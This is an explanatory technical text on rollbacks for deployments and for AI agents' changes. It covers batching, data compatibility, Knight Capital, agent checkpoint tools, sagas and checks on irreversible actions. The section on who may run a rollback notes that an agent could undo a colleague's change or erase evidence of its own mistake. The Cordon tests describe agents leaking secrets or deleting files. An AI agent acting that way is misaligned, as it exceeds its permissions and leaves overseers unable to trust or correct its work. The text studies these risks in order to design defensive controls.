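### From 100 changed servers to none

The shop's rollback restores one setting on 20 servers at a time. Each batch takes two minutes. In that time, a tool moves traffic away from the servers, sets their limit back to 50, restarts them and waits for them to reconnect, and then the verifier runs its checks.

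| Minutes | Servers still at 80 | Sum of limits | Connections needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13,000 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 80 | 12,400 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 60 | 11,800 | 11,500 |
| 6 | 40 | 11,200 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 20 | 10,600 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

After the first batch, the servers need exactly as many connections as the database accepts. Refusals may stop briefly, but even a small rise in traffic will bring them back. After the second batch, the limits total less than 12,000, so the order service can no longer overload the database, however busy it gets.

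A check made while the first 20 servers are restarting would show no overload, because those servers hold no connections and the limits of the other 180 add up to only 11,400. The overload returns when the 20 servers reconnect and the sum rises to 12,400.

The rollback continues after the overload ends because nobody chose or tested the combination of 60 servers at 80 and 140 at 50. It leaves only 200 connections to spare, so adding three servers with the new limit would use them up. Keeping this combination would be repairing forward. The next fault would also be harder for engineers to handle if a server's behavior depended on which group it was in. The last three batches are less urgent, though, so the operators can take longer over them or wait until the peak has passed.

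Larger batches end the overload sooner but put more load on the servers that keep running:

| Batch size | Time until the overload ends | Time to finish | Extra load on each remaining server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 11% |
| 66 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 49% |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 100% |

The middle row follows AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, which suggests replacing 33% of the fleet at a time if a rollback has to be fast. Reverting all 100 servers at once would restart half the fleet at the busiest time of day. The other half already need 75 connections each but can open only 50, so doubling their load would make far more requests time out. The restarted servers would then reconnect all at once, much as Google's programs did.

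### When a single step is better

Reverting servers in batches preserves the capacity of those that still work. If a change breaks every request, the changed servers have no useful capacity to preserve, and operators should revert them all at once. They should also revert all the changed servers at once when only 2 of 200 have changed, or when the old and new versions can't run side by side.

Rolling back in a single step also works well when it requires no restart. In a blue/green deployment, operators keep the old servers (blue) running while a second set (green) takes over the traffic. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* explains that one action can then send the traffic back to blue immediately. But AWS also notes that ECS, Amazon's service for running programs in containers, removes the old servers when the soak window ends. After that, a rollback means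 deploying the old version again.

The old set can take over only if its data are current, so AWS's *Best Practices for Managing Data Synchronization and Schema Changes* says that both sets need up-to-date data. In the shop, both sets would use the same database, so their data would match, but their connections would count toward the same maximum of 12,000. The green servers would have to release their connections before the blue ones could open enough.

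A rollback, in one step or several, should usually start before anyone understands the fault. AWS advises customers to reduce the harm first, even before they know whether the new deployment caused the problem. This advice is sound when the operators know that the old state still works, but they don't always know this.

### Old versions and new data

A rollback can fail because the old version of a program can't read data that the new version wrote. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri, names changes in how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason that Amazon can't roll back. For example, suppose a new version of the order service compresses its records before saving them. If the operators restore the old version an hour later, it won't be able to read any record saved in that hour.

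A change much smaller than a new file format can also cause failures during a rollback. Pokkunuri describes two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running. A server closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. A deployment raises the interval to ten seconds, a change of one number. Servers with the old version then keep closing their connections to servers with the new one. This happens during both the rollout and the rollback, because the two versions run side by side in each.

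Amazon's remedy is to divide such a change into two deployments. In Pokkunuri's example, a service stores its data in a format called XML and needs to move to another, JSON:

| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to return to the version before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | XML | XML | |
| 2. Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON exists yet |
| 3. Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because version 2 reads both |

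Rolling back from version 3 to version 1 is not safe, because version 1 can't read JSON. Amazon therefore waits, usually a few days, between deploying version 2 and deploying version 3, until it is confident that it won't need version 1 again. It also confirms that every server has version 2 before it starts on version 3. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, and a single server left on version 1 would fail as soon as it had to read JSON. Even after every server has version 3, the service must keep reading XML until all the old data has been converted.

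The sequence of a rollback matters when one service writes data that another reads. Suppose an order service writes records that a warehouse service reads. The rollout updates the warehouse service first, so that it can read the new format before the order service starts writing it. The rollback reverts the order service first, so that it stops writing the new format before the warehouse service loses the ability to read it. Some version of the warehouse service must still be able to read the new-format records already in the database.

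A change that only adds a field to each record doesn't need two deployments if the old version ignores the field and keeps it when saving the record. If it dropped the field, old servers would gradually erase the new data as they updated records.

An agent could easily put the code that reads a new data format and the code that writes it into one deployment, since each may be only a few lines. Every check of the running service could pass, and the problem would appear only when somebody tried to roll back to a version that can't read the new data. So operators need to test the rollback as well as the new version.

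### Knight Capital

A rollback can spread a fault, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a system of eight servers to divide customers' stock orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The servers still held an old feature, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the feature. In July 2012 engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with that flag would run the new code on an updated server but Power Peg on a server that had not been updated.

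Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, starting on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. The staged rollout didn't expose the mistake, because the trading program that used the flag did not start until August 1. That morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

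When trading began, the eighth server sent new orders continuously because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

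The rollback restored old code that had been harmless only while no order carried the flag. A recorded state is safe to restore only if it works with the requests and data the system receives now.

The order names several missing controls. A second check of the deployment could have found the eighth server. No control compared the trading orders leaving the system with those entering it, and staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting would probably have been the best first step, because with losses of $10 million a minute, even a two-minute check between batches was too expensive. With the system offline, staff could have removed the new code from one server, sent that server a flagged test order and seen the fault before it reached the other six.

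### Restoring the agent with its environment

If the agent retries, it needs to know the current state of the restored system and have a record of what failed. In the shop, an agent without that record would see timeouts and a limit of 50, and could easily raise the limit to 80 again.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context (the text the model works from) and workspace files at each decision the model makes. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which explanations it has ruled out. The system then restores the context and files to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

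Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. With GPT-5.4, agents completed 62.2% of the assignments when they could only continue from where they were, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Removing any one part made the results much worse:

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
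| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than agents that never went back. When the system restored the context but not the files, the abandoned changes stayed in the workspace but no longer appeared in the agent's context. Without the note, the agent risked repeating the same unsuccessful decision.

In one assignment, the agent had to repair a program that reads astronomy images and then make a catalog, without changing six deliberately damaged test files. An agent that could only continue ran the catalog tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and the replacements it made didn't match the originals. An agent that started over after each failure got the originals back but lost its repairs every time, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind made the same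 mistake, but it returned to the moment just before it, kept the repairs and finished the assignment.

These results probably overstate the benefit for live systems. After each failed submission, a hidden program reported the first requirement the agent had missed, and an operator rarely has such a complete checker. The assignments also include many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which favors a system that can undo them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it could not return the shop's servers to their old limit.

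*Planarian* saves files and running programs, and records how to reverse each change the agent makes to a remote database. To roll back, it stops the agent's local programs, reverses the database changes from newest to oldest, restores the files and only then restarts the programs, so that nothing can change during the restore. It refuses requests it can't reverse. In tests on system and database administration, it made tasks take 1% to 3% longer.

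Planarian assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. That is reasonable for a private copy, but customers change the shop's order database all the time. A live version would have to leave alone any order that a customer has edited since the agent changed it.

Planarian also leaves the agent's full history in place and adds a notice that a rollback has happened. AgentRewind removes the abandoned part of the history and keeps only the note. The drop from 87.8% to 65.9% when AgentRewind did not restore the context is some evidence for removing the abandoned part, though nobody has compared the two systems directly.

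Another design decision is how far back to go. The system by Yu and colleagues looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent:

r* = max { i : restoring checkpoint i removes the failure condition }

This keeps as much finished work as possible. In the shop, the rule would stop the rollback at 20 changed servers, the stage that passed its soak window. That could suit an agent about to try a limit of 55. Operators who want a system they know well would still restore the limit of 50 on every server, because nobody had accepted the change on those 20.

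Yu and colleagues also divide the agent's memory into four parts: the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the latest one failed.

Sometimes the fault began with a wrong entry in the agent's memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that traces which later claims, plans and actions depended on such an entry. The method keeps those with independent support and reruns the affected steps that matter to the result. If the agent had noted from an outdated manual that the database accepts 20,000 connections, the method would mark every plan based on that number, but not the measured count of timeouts.

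Such tools are still uncommon. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed, and that count includes systems that can correct only the agent's own memory. Existing tools also leave gaps. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in 67.2% of 1,735 agent runs a rollback left out state that later work relied on, so an agent should repeat its earlier checks after a restore.

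### Who may run the rollback

Any failed check should be enough to stop a rollout, and anyone on the team should be able to stop one, because stopping does little harm and is easy to reverse. Restoring the old state requires write access, which neither the verifier nor the agent should have at that point. A separate program can restore it, with permission only to put back recorded states. The verifier signals this program to start, and the program continues to the next batch only if the verifier's checks pass. More drastic actions need more approval. For example, the program could restore a connection limit without approval, but a person should decide whether to replace the database with a backup.

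The agent can still ask for a rollback. In the system by Yu and colleagues, it does this by calling a tool with a single field for its reason. The call prompts a review without changing the environment. A separate call to the model decides whether to go back, and another step chooses the checkpoint. The system also runs reviews at intervals, in case the agent doesn't recognize that it is failing. When only the agent could prompt a review, the share of tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 73.4%. However, the reviewer uses the same model as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes.

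AgentRewind and Planarian let the agent start a rollback itself. This makes sense in a private workspace, where a bad decision wastes only the agent's own work. On a live system, an agent with that power could undo a colleague's change or remove the evidence of its own mistake.

### Rehearsing the way back

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are and argues that an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act alone. The operator also needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested recovery path, and protection for work done since. In the paper's experiments, most of the expected recoveries worked, but undoing a merge in the version control system Git had an exception, and one kind of restoration depended on the web browser.

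Amazon rehearses rollbacks with what it calls upgrade-downgrade testing. Engineers set up a test system that resembles the live one and send it realistic traffic. They deploy the new version to about half the servers, then to the rest, and roll it back in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. The test passes if no errors or unexpected behavior appear at any stage.

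Two of Amazon's test systems missed faults because they were too simple. One had a single server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran together. The other had several servers, but engineers updated them all at once to save time. Amazon now uses several servers for each service and the same deployment settings in testing as in production. By the same reasoning, the shop should rehearse with batches, a shared database and enough traffic to put a noticeable load on the database.

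A rehearsal also measures how long the rollback takes. Microsoft considers about 10 minutes a practical target for returning Azure Front Door to its last known good configuration automatically. The shop's plan takes 10 minutes, but only if each batch needs no more than two minutes. If servers take five minutes to refill their caches after a restart, the overload will last at least 10 minutes instead of four, and the operators may prefer larger batches.

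The operators can practice a rollback during the live rollout with little extra effort. After the agent has changed the first 2 servers, the rollback program can restore them to 50, the verifier can check them, and the program can apply 80 again before the soak window starts. This would reveal an expired credential or a missing snapshot while only 1% of requests are at risk. It would not show what happens when 20 servers reconnect at once, so the operators still need the larger rehearsal. They should repeat that rehearsal whenever the rollback program, its permissions or the format of the stored data changes.

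## Effects that cannot be rolled back

Even a well-rehearsed rollback restores only the settings, programs and data that the operator controls, so it can't retrieve an email that a customer has already read.

### Reversible, compensable and final actions

An agent's actions fall into three classes, depending on what an operator can do about them afterward:

| Class | Example | Remedy | What remains |
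|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent raises the connection limit from 50 to 80 | Set it back to 50 | Nothing in the setting itself |
| Compensable | The agent charges a customer twice | Refund one charge | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a bank fee |
| Final | The agent emails one customer's address to another | None | The other customer knows the address |

Whether a change can be rolled back depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a table, for example, is reversible only if a recent backup exists. Brown and Patterson noted in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that the line between recoverable and non-recoverable changes is hard to draw. An operator therefore can't rely on a fixed list of reversible commands.

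Compensation is often incomplete. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, says that a customer who cancels a flight may not get all the money back. Reversible actions can also cost more. *Enterprise Integration Patterns* notes that hotels and airlines often charge less for reservations that customers can't cancel. An agent told to find the cheapest room will tend to pick one of these unless it is also told to require free cancellation.

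### When later work builds on the change

A reversible change gets harder to undo as people use the system. Restoring yesterday's database also deletes today's orders, and restoring only the changed value leaves the change's other effects in place.

Suppose an agent enters the price of a kettle as $4 instead of $40, and 300 customers buy one before anybody notices. Correcting the price takes one database write, but the shop still has 300 orders that bring in $10,800 less than they should.

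The shop could cancel every order that depended on the wrong price, which database engineers call a cascading abort. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, present compensation as a way to undo a transaction that has affected others without cascading aborts. To compensate, the shop might accept the loss on kettles it has already shipped and let the other customers choose between paying the full price and getting a refund.

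A soak window makes this problem worse because customers keep relying on the change while the verifier watches it. A 12-hour window could leave 12 times as many orders to sort out as a one-hour window.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different kinds of rollback preserve later work when agents edit their own setup, such as their instructions and tools. In each of 300 tasks, a legitimate change followed the agent's edit, and the rollback had to remove only the edit. Restoring a full snapshot always failed because it also erased the later change. Restoring only the values that the edit had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the later change was in a different part of the setup, but in only 159 when it was in the same part, for example when both added an item to one list.

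Comparing version numbers before a restore won't reveal every such conflict. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that accepts plain language, gives an example in which one operation installs a software package and a later one installs another package that needs it. Removing the first package breaks the second, even if the two operations never touched the same file.

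### Sagas

The standard way to organize compensation comes from databases, where a long transaction holds resources and delays shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did.

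Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car. If the car booking fails, a saga could run like this:

1. The agent books the flight. A log outside the agent's control records the confirmation number and the action that would cancel the booking.
2. The agent books the hotel, and the log records the same details.
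3. The car booking fails. The software tries again in case the fault was temporary, then looks for another rental company.
4. If it finds no car, it cancels the hotel, using the confirmation number from the log, and records the cancellation.
5. It cancels the flight in the same way.

Before step 4, it may be better to ask the customer, who might be happy to take the train. In a similar example from Microsoft, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Microsoft recommends offering a different hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel the flights.

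A compensation can fail too. If the hotel's system is down at step 4, the software needs to record how far it got so that it can resume there later. Each step must also be idempotent, meaning that it is safe to repeat. The hotel may have canceled the room and sent a refund just before the connection broke, and a second request must not produce a second refund. If retries keep failing, the system should alert a person and include the reason.

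Microsoft notes that compensating actions don't have to run in the exact reverse order of the original steps, and that some can run in parallel. For example, if the right to a flight refund expires within the hour, the software should cancel the flight before the hotel.

A saga also exposes its unfinished work to other people. In the few minutes before the cancellation, another customer may find the hotel full and book elsewhere. Canceling the booking makes the room available again, but the hotel has still lost that customer. Microsoft suggests placing short holds on everything the task needs and confirming the bookings only once all the holds are in place.

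The log must survive any rollback of the agent itself. Ding and colleagues count outside commitments as part of an agent's lasting state and argue that they must remain traceable to whatever authorized them. If a rollback erased the agent's memory of the flight and no other record existed, the booking would remain, but nobody would have the number needed to cancel it.

### Robust Agent Compensation

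Sagas are harder to write for agents, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't list every possible sequence in advance. RAC, the system by Perera and colleagues, records every tool call and builds the compensation plan from that record. After a failure, it retries if the error looks temporary, then queries a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for all the completed actions, starting with the latest, and tells the agent what happened.

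To do this, RAC must find the action that offsets the original one, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It checks the developer's settings first, then the tool's own description. If it finds no match in either, it queries a language model.

One test asked agents to book separate flights for three people, on a system that always rejected the third booking. A run succeeded only if the first two bookings were canceled. Each method had three runs with each model:

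| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions on recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM, which plans steps and compensations in advance | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's published code to get it working. But the results give little reason to trust any of these methods with real bookings. In these tests, RAC relied on the language model to match actions with their compensations, which may partly explain its results. A developer can avoid that source of error by writing the pairs by hand.

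RAC did better on a scheduling task in which a machine broke down permanently, succeeding in all three runs with each model. SagaLLM succeeded in two runs with Gemini and none with GPT-5.4. In an extra test without limits on its planning, SagaLLM got stuck in a loop and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. On a live system, each compensation would be another change that somebody might have to undo.

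Two of RAC's design choices are risky for live systems. First, its published procedure stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error, so if it can't cancel the hotel, it never tries to cancel the flight. Second, if it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every such tool would block harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. A safer default would be to list the tools known to be harmless and treat the effects of any other tool without a compensation as irreversible.

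### Rewind, repair and replay

Another approach is to restore the whole system and then put other people's work back. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built such a system for an email server. A program between the users and the server records every request that changes or displays stored data. If an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and loses mail, recovery has three steps:

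1. Rewind. The operator restores all stored data to a time before the mistake.
2. Repair. The operator corrects the filter, or makes any other change.
3. Replay. The system carries out the recorded requests again, so the lost mail arrives a second time and passes through the corrected filter.

The recording stores what each user wanted to do, such as delete a particular message, rather than the resulting change to the stored data, because copying the old changes back would overwrite the repair. Operators can also edit the recording before replaying it. If an agent sends its requests through the same program as everyone else, operators could remove the agent's requests and replay the rest.

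This would take care of today's orders at the shop, but not the kettle sales. After a replay with the right price, the database would show 300 orders at $40, but the customers would still have confirmations for $4. Brown and Patterson's system detects when a replay contradicts something a user has already seen, and compensates in a way that suits the application. If nobody has seen the old result, no compensation is needed, because the difference is the intended repair. The shop would also have to keep the replay from charging every card again.

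The prototype could store days or weeks of requests on a single disk, with only a small loss of speed. But it rewinds one service with one entry point and a well-defined set of requests. The order service shares data with warehouses, banks and delivery companies, and the shop can't rewind their systems.

### Holding effects back until acceptance

The need for compensation disappears if nothing leaves the system until a verifier has accepted it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that works this way. In their main example, an agent investigates an outage:

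1. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key. Cordon records where the information came from and keeps track of anything derived from it.
2. The agent writes a note about the repair. Cordon saves the note in a private copy of the files, called the shadow state. The agent can read its own changes, but nobody else can.
3. The agent asks to post a summary on Slack. Cordon puts the message in an outbox without sending it.
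4. Cordon checks the whole task. It can see that the message derives from a file with a secret in it, even if the key itself no longer appears in the text.
5. If the task passes, Cordon copies the files to their real location and sends the message. Otherwise, it discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that combined nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files at once. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45 tasks. Cordon stopped the effect in all 45, while versions of the existing defenses stopped it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26.

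That perfect score probably overstates how well Cordon would work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around harm that becomes visible only across several steps, the kind Cordon is built to detect. They also built the competing defenses themselves and used a single model. On ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate, so it doesn't seem to work by blocking everything.

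In 15 trials using five scripted failures and no AI model, rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. The median was 179 milliseconds including the failed step and a check that work could continue. Rollback passed that check in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git passed in none, because it left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup passed in 12 and failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

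Cordon is so fast because it only discards a private copy. Nobody has used the changes yet, so its speed is weak evidence of how long a live rollback would take, such as the one in the shop's ten-minute plan. Checking and approving took longer. With every request approved, the average task time rose from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds, or about 23%. A person who needed ten minutes to read a request would add far more.

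Cordon can hold back only effects that pass through its outbox, which a plugin with hidden effects can bypass. A message cannot be recalled once Cordon has sent it. If the system crashes while sending, Cordon resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This avoids duplicates, but a person may have to find out whether the message arrived.

Holding everything back also conflicts with the soak window. A private copy can't show how the database behaves at the evening peak with a limit of 80, because no customers use it. NaSh's design for files fits a soak window better because it applies a change to the real files immediately and stores the old versions separately. Other programs can then use the change while it remains reversible. An operator could combine the two approaches by making the new limit live but holding the agent's all-clear message to customers in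 an outbox.

### Which actions can wait

Some actions lose nothing during a soak window, while others are useless by the end of it:

| Action | Can it wait? |
|---|---|
| Delete an old table after moving its data | Yes, usually for weeks |
| Email 20,000 customers about new delivery times | Yes, if the change is some days away |
| Charge a card | Partly; the shop can reserve the amount now and collect it later |
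| Send a code for resetting a password | No; the customer is waiting for it |
| Wake the engineer on call during an outage | No; the harm continues in the meantime |

Waiting makes a final action safer only if it produces new evidence. Holding an email in the outbox for an hour won't reveal that it contains a wrong date, and neither will any measurement of the service, so someone has to read it. Waiting can produce evidence about the old table if the operators rename it before deleting it. Any program that still needs the table will then fail, and the operators can restore the name in seconds. If the monthly accounts run during the wait and nothing fails, they can delete the table with much more confidence.

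A held action can also become wrong while it waits. An apology for late delivery makes no sense if the parcel arrives during the soak window. The verifier therefore has to check the facts again just before release.

Holding an action can also stop the agent's work if the next step needs the reply. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that the software skip a held request and everything that depends on it, carry on with the rest, and ask the user only when no other work remains. In one data analysis script, they expect this to combine four permission requests into one.

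### Interfaces that state an undo deadline

An agent can plan around an action's reversibility only if it knows how long the action can be undone. Gyawali and colleagues propose that services offer an undo command for each action where possible, and include the conditions for using it in every reply. A service might allow cancellation for 24 hours, or let a customer stop a rented machine without refunding the payment. A service that calls other services to do its work passes on the earliest of their undo deadlines.

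For a task with several actions, if action i happens at time tᵢ and remains reversible for dᵢ hours, the deadline for undoing the whole task is:

D = min(tᵢ + dᵢ)

Suppose an agent books a flight at hour 0 with 24 hours to cancel, and a hotel at hour 1 with six hours to cancel. The hotel's deadline comes first, at hour 7. If the cancellations take half an hour, a soak window that starts at hour 1 can last at most five and a half hours. If the verifier needs 12 hours, the agent should book a hotel with a longer cancellation period, or the operators should treat the hotel booking as final.

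This part of NaSh is a proposal, and Gyawali and colleagues haven't tested it. It would also depend on service providers writing working undo commands. Until they do, operators can keep their own list of deadlines for the services their agents use most.

### When agents can't undo changes to themselves

Even changes that stay inside an agent's own software can be hard to reverse. Sah and colleagues gave a model 600 tasks that required it to edit its own setup and write a way to undo the edit. They tested each undo from 40 starting states that the model hadn't seen, 20 of them unusual. To pass, an undo had to work from at least 19 of the 20 unusual states and at least 19 of the other 20.

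The edit was useful in 478 of the 600 tasks and didn't do its job in the other 122. Of the useful edits, 281 had an undo that passed and 197 (41%) had no safe undo. None of the 197 was a simple change to a setting. The largest group, 75, involved the chain of small programs that each request passes through, where an undo must also restore the programs' original order.

Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to write a better undo. They varied the operations it could use and the detail of the feedback:

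| Operations available | Feedback | Safe undo found, of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | General | 0 |
| Original set | Exact location of what was wrong | 38 |
| Extended set | General | 180 |
| Extended set | Exact location of what was wrong | 167 |

The extended set of operations could restore files, restore the order of a list, and close network connections. Most failures came from the lack of such operations, so asking the model to try harder did not help. More detailed feedback improved results with the original set but slightly worsened them with the extended one. A second model also benefited from the extra operations, but did not show that drop.

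The 180 is probably optimistic, because Sah and colleagues chose the extra operations after studying these same failures. On 300 new tasks, testing each undo from 20 starting states instead of two cut the rate of false passes from 16.8% to zero, but the share of tasks with an accepted undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

Saving the old values was also more reliable than having a model write an undo. In the 300 tasks where a later change had to survive, restoring saved values worked whenever the model's undo did, and in many cases where it didn't. Operators should save the old values where they can, and use a written undo for things a saved copy can't restore, such as an open network connection.

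Neither method reverses what the agent did while the edit was live. Wang and Qi found that one deployed change altered 17% of task outcomes beyond noise, and restoring the old instructions would not correct those results.

### Checking final actions before they happen

The most important check on an irreversible action must come before it, because a later check can only limit further harm. Microsoft recommends identifying irreversible steps in advance and placing them after all critical validations. In the travel example, an agent would hold the flight, hotel and car first, and buy the nonrefundable ticket last.

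Suppose the agent is about to email a voucher to all 20,000 customers. Before the emails go out, a program can compare the recipients with the customer database, test the link and confirm that each message contains only the recipient's own details. A person can read a sample. These checks can't catch every problem, for the same reasons that tests before deployment can't, so the operators also have to decide whether to let an agent send such messages at all.

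If they allow it, they can still send the messages in stages. The system sends 50, and the verifier looks for complaints and failed vouchers before releasing more. If the messages turn out to contain other customers' addresses, stopping there keeps the remaining 19,950 messages from going out, but 50 people have already received someone else's address.
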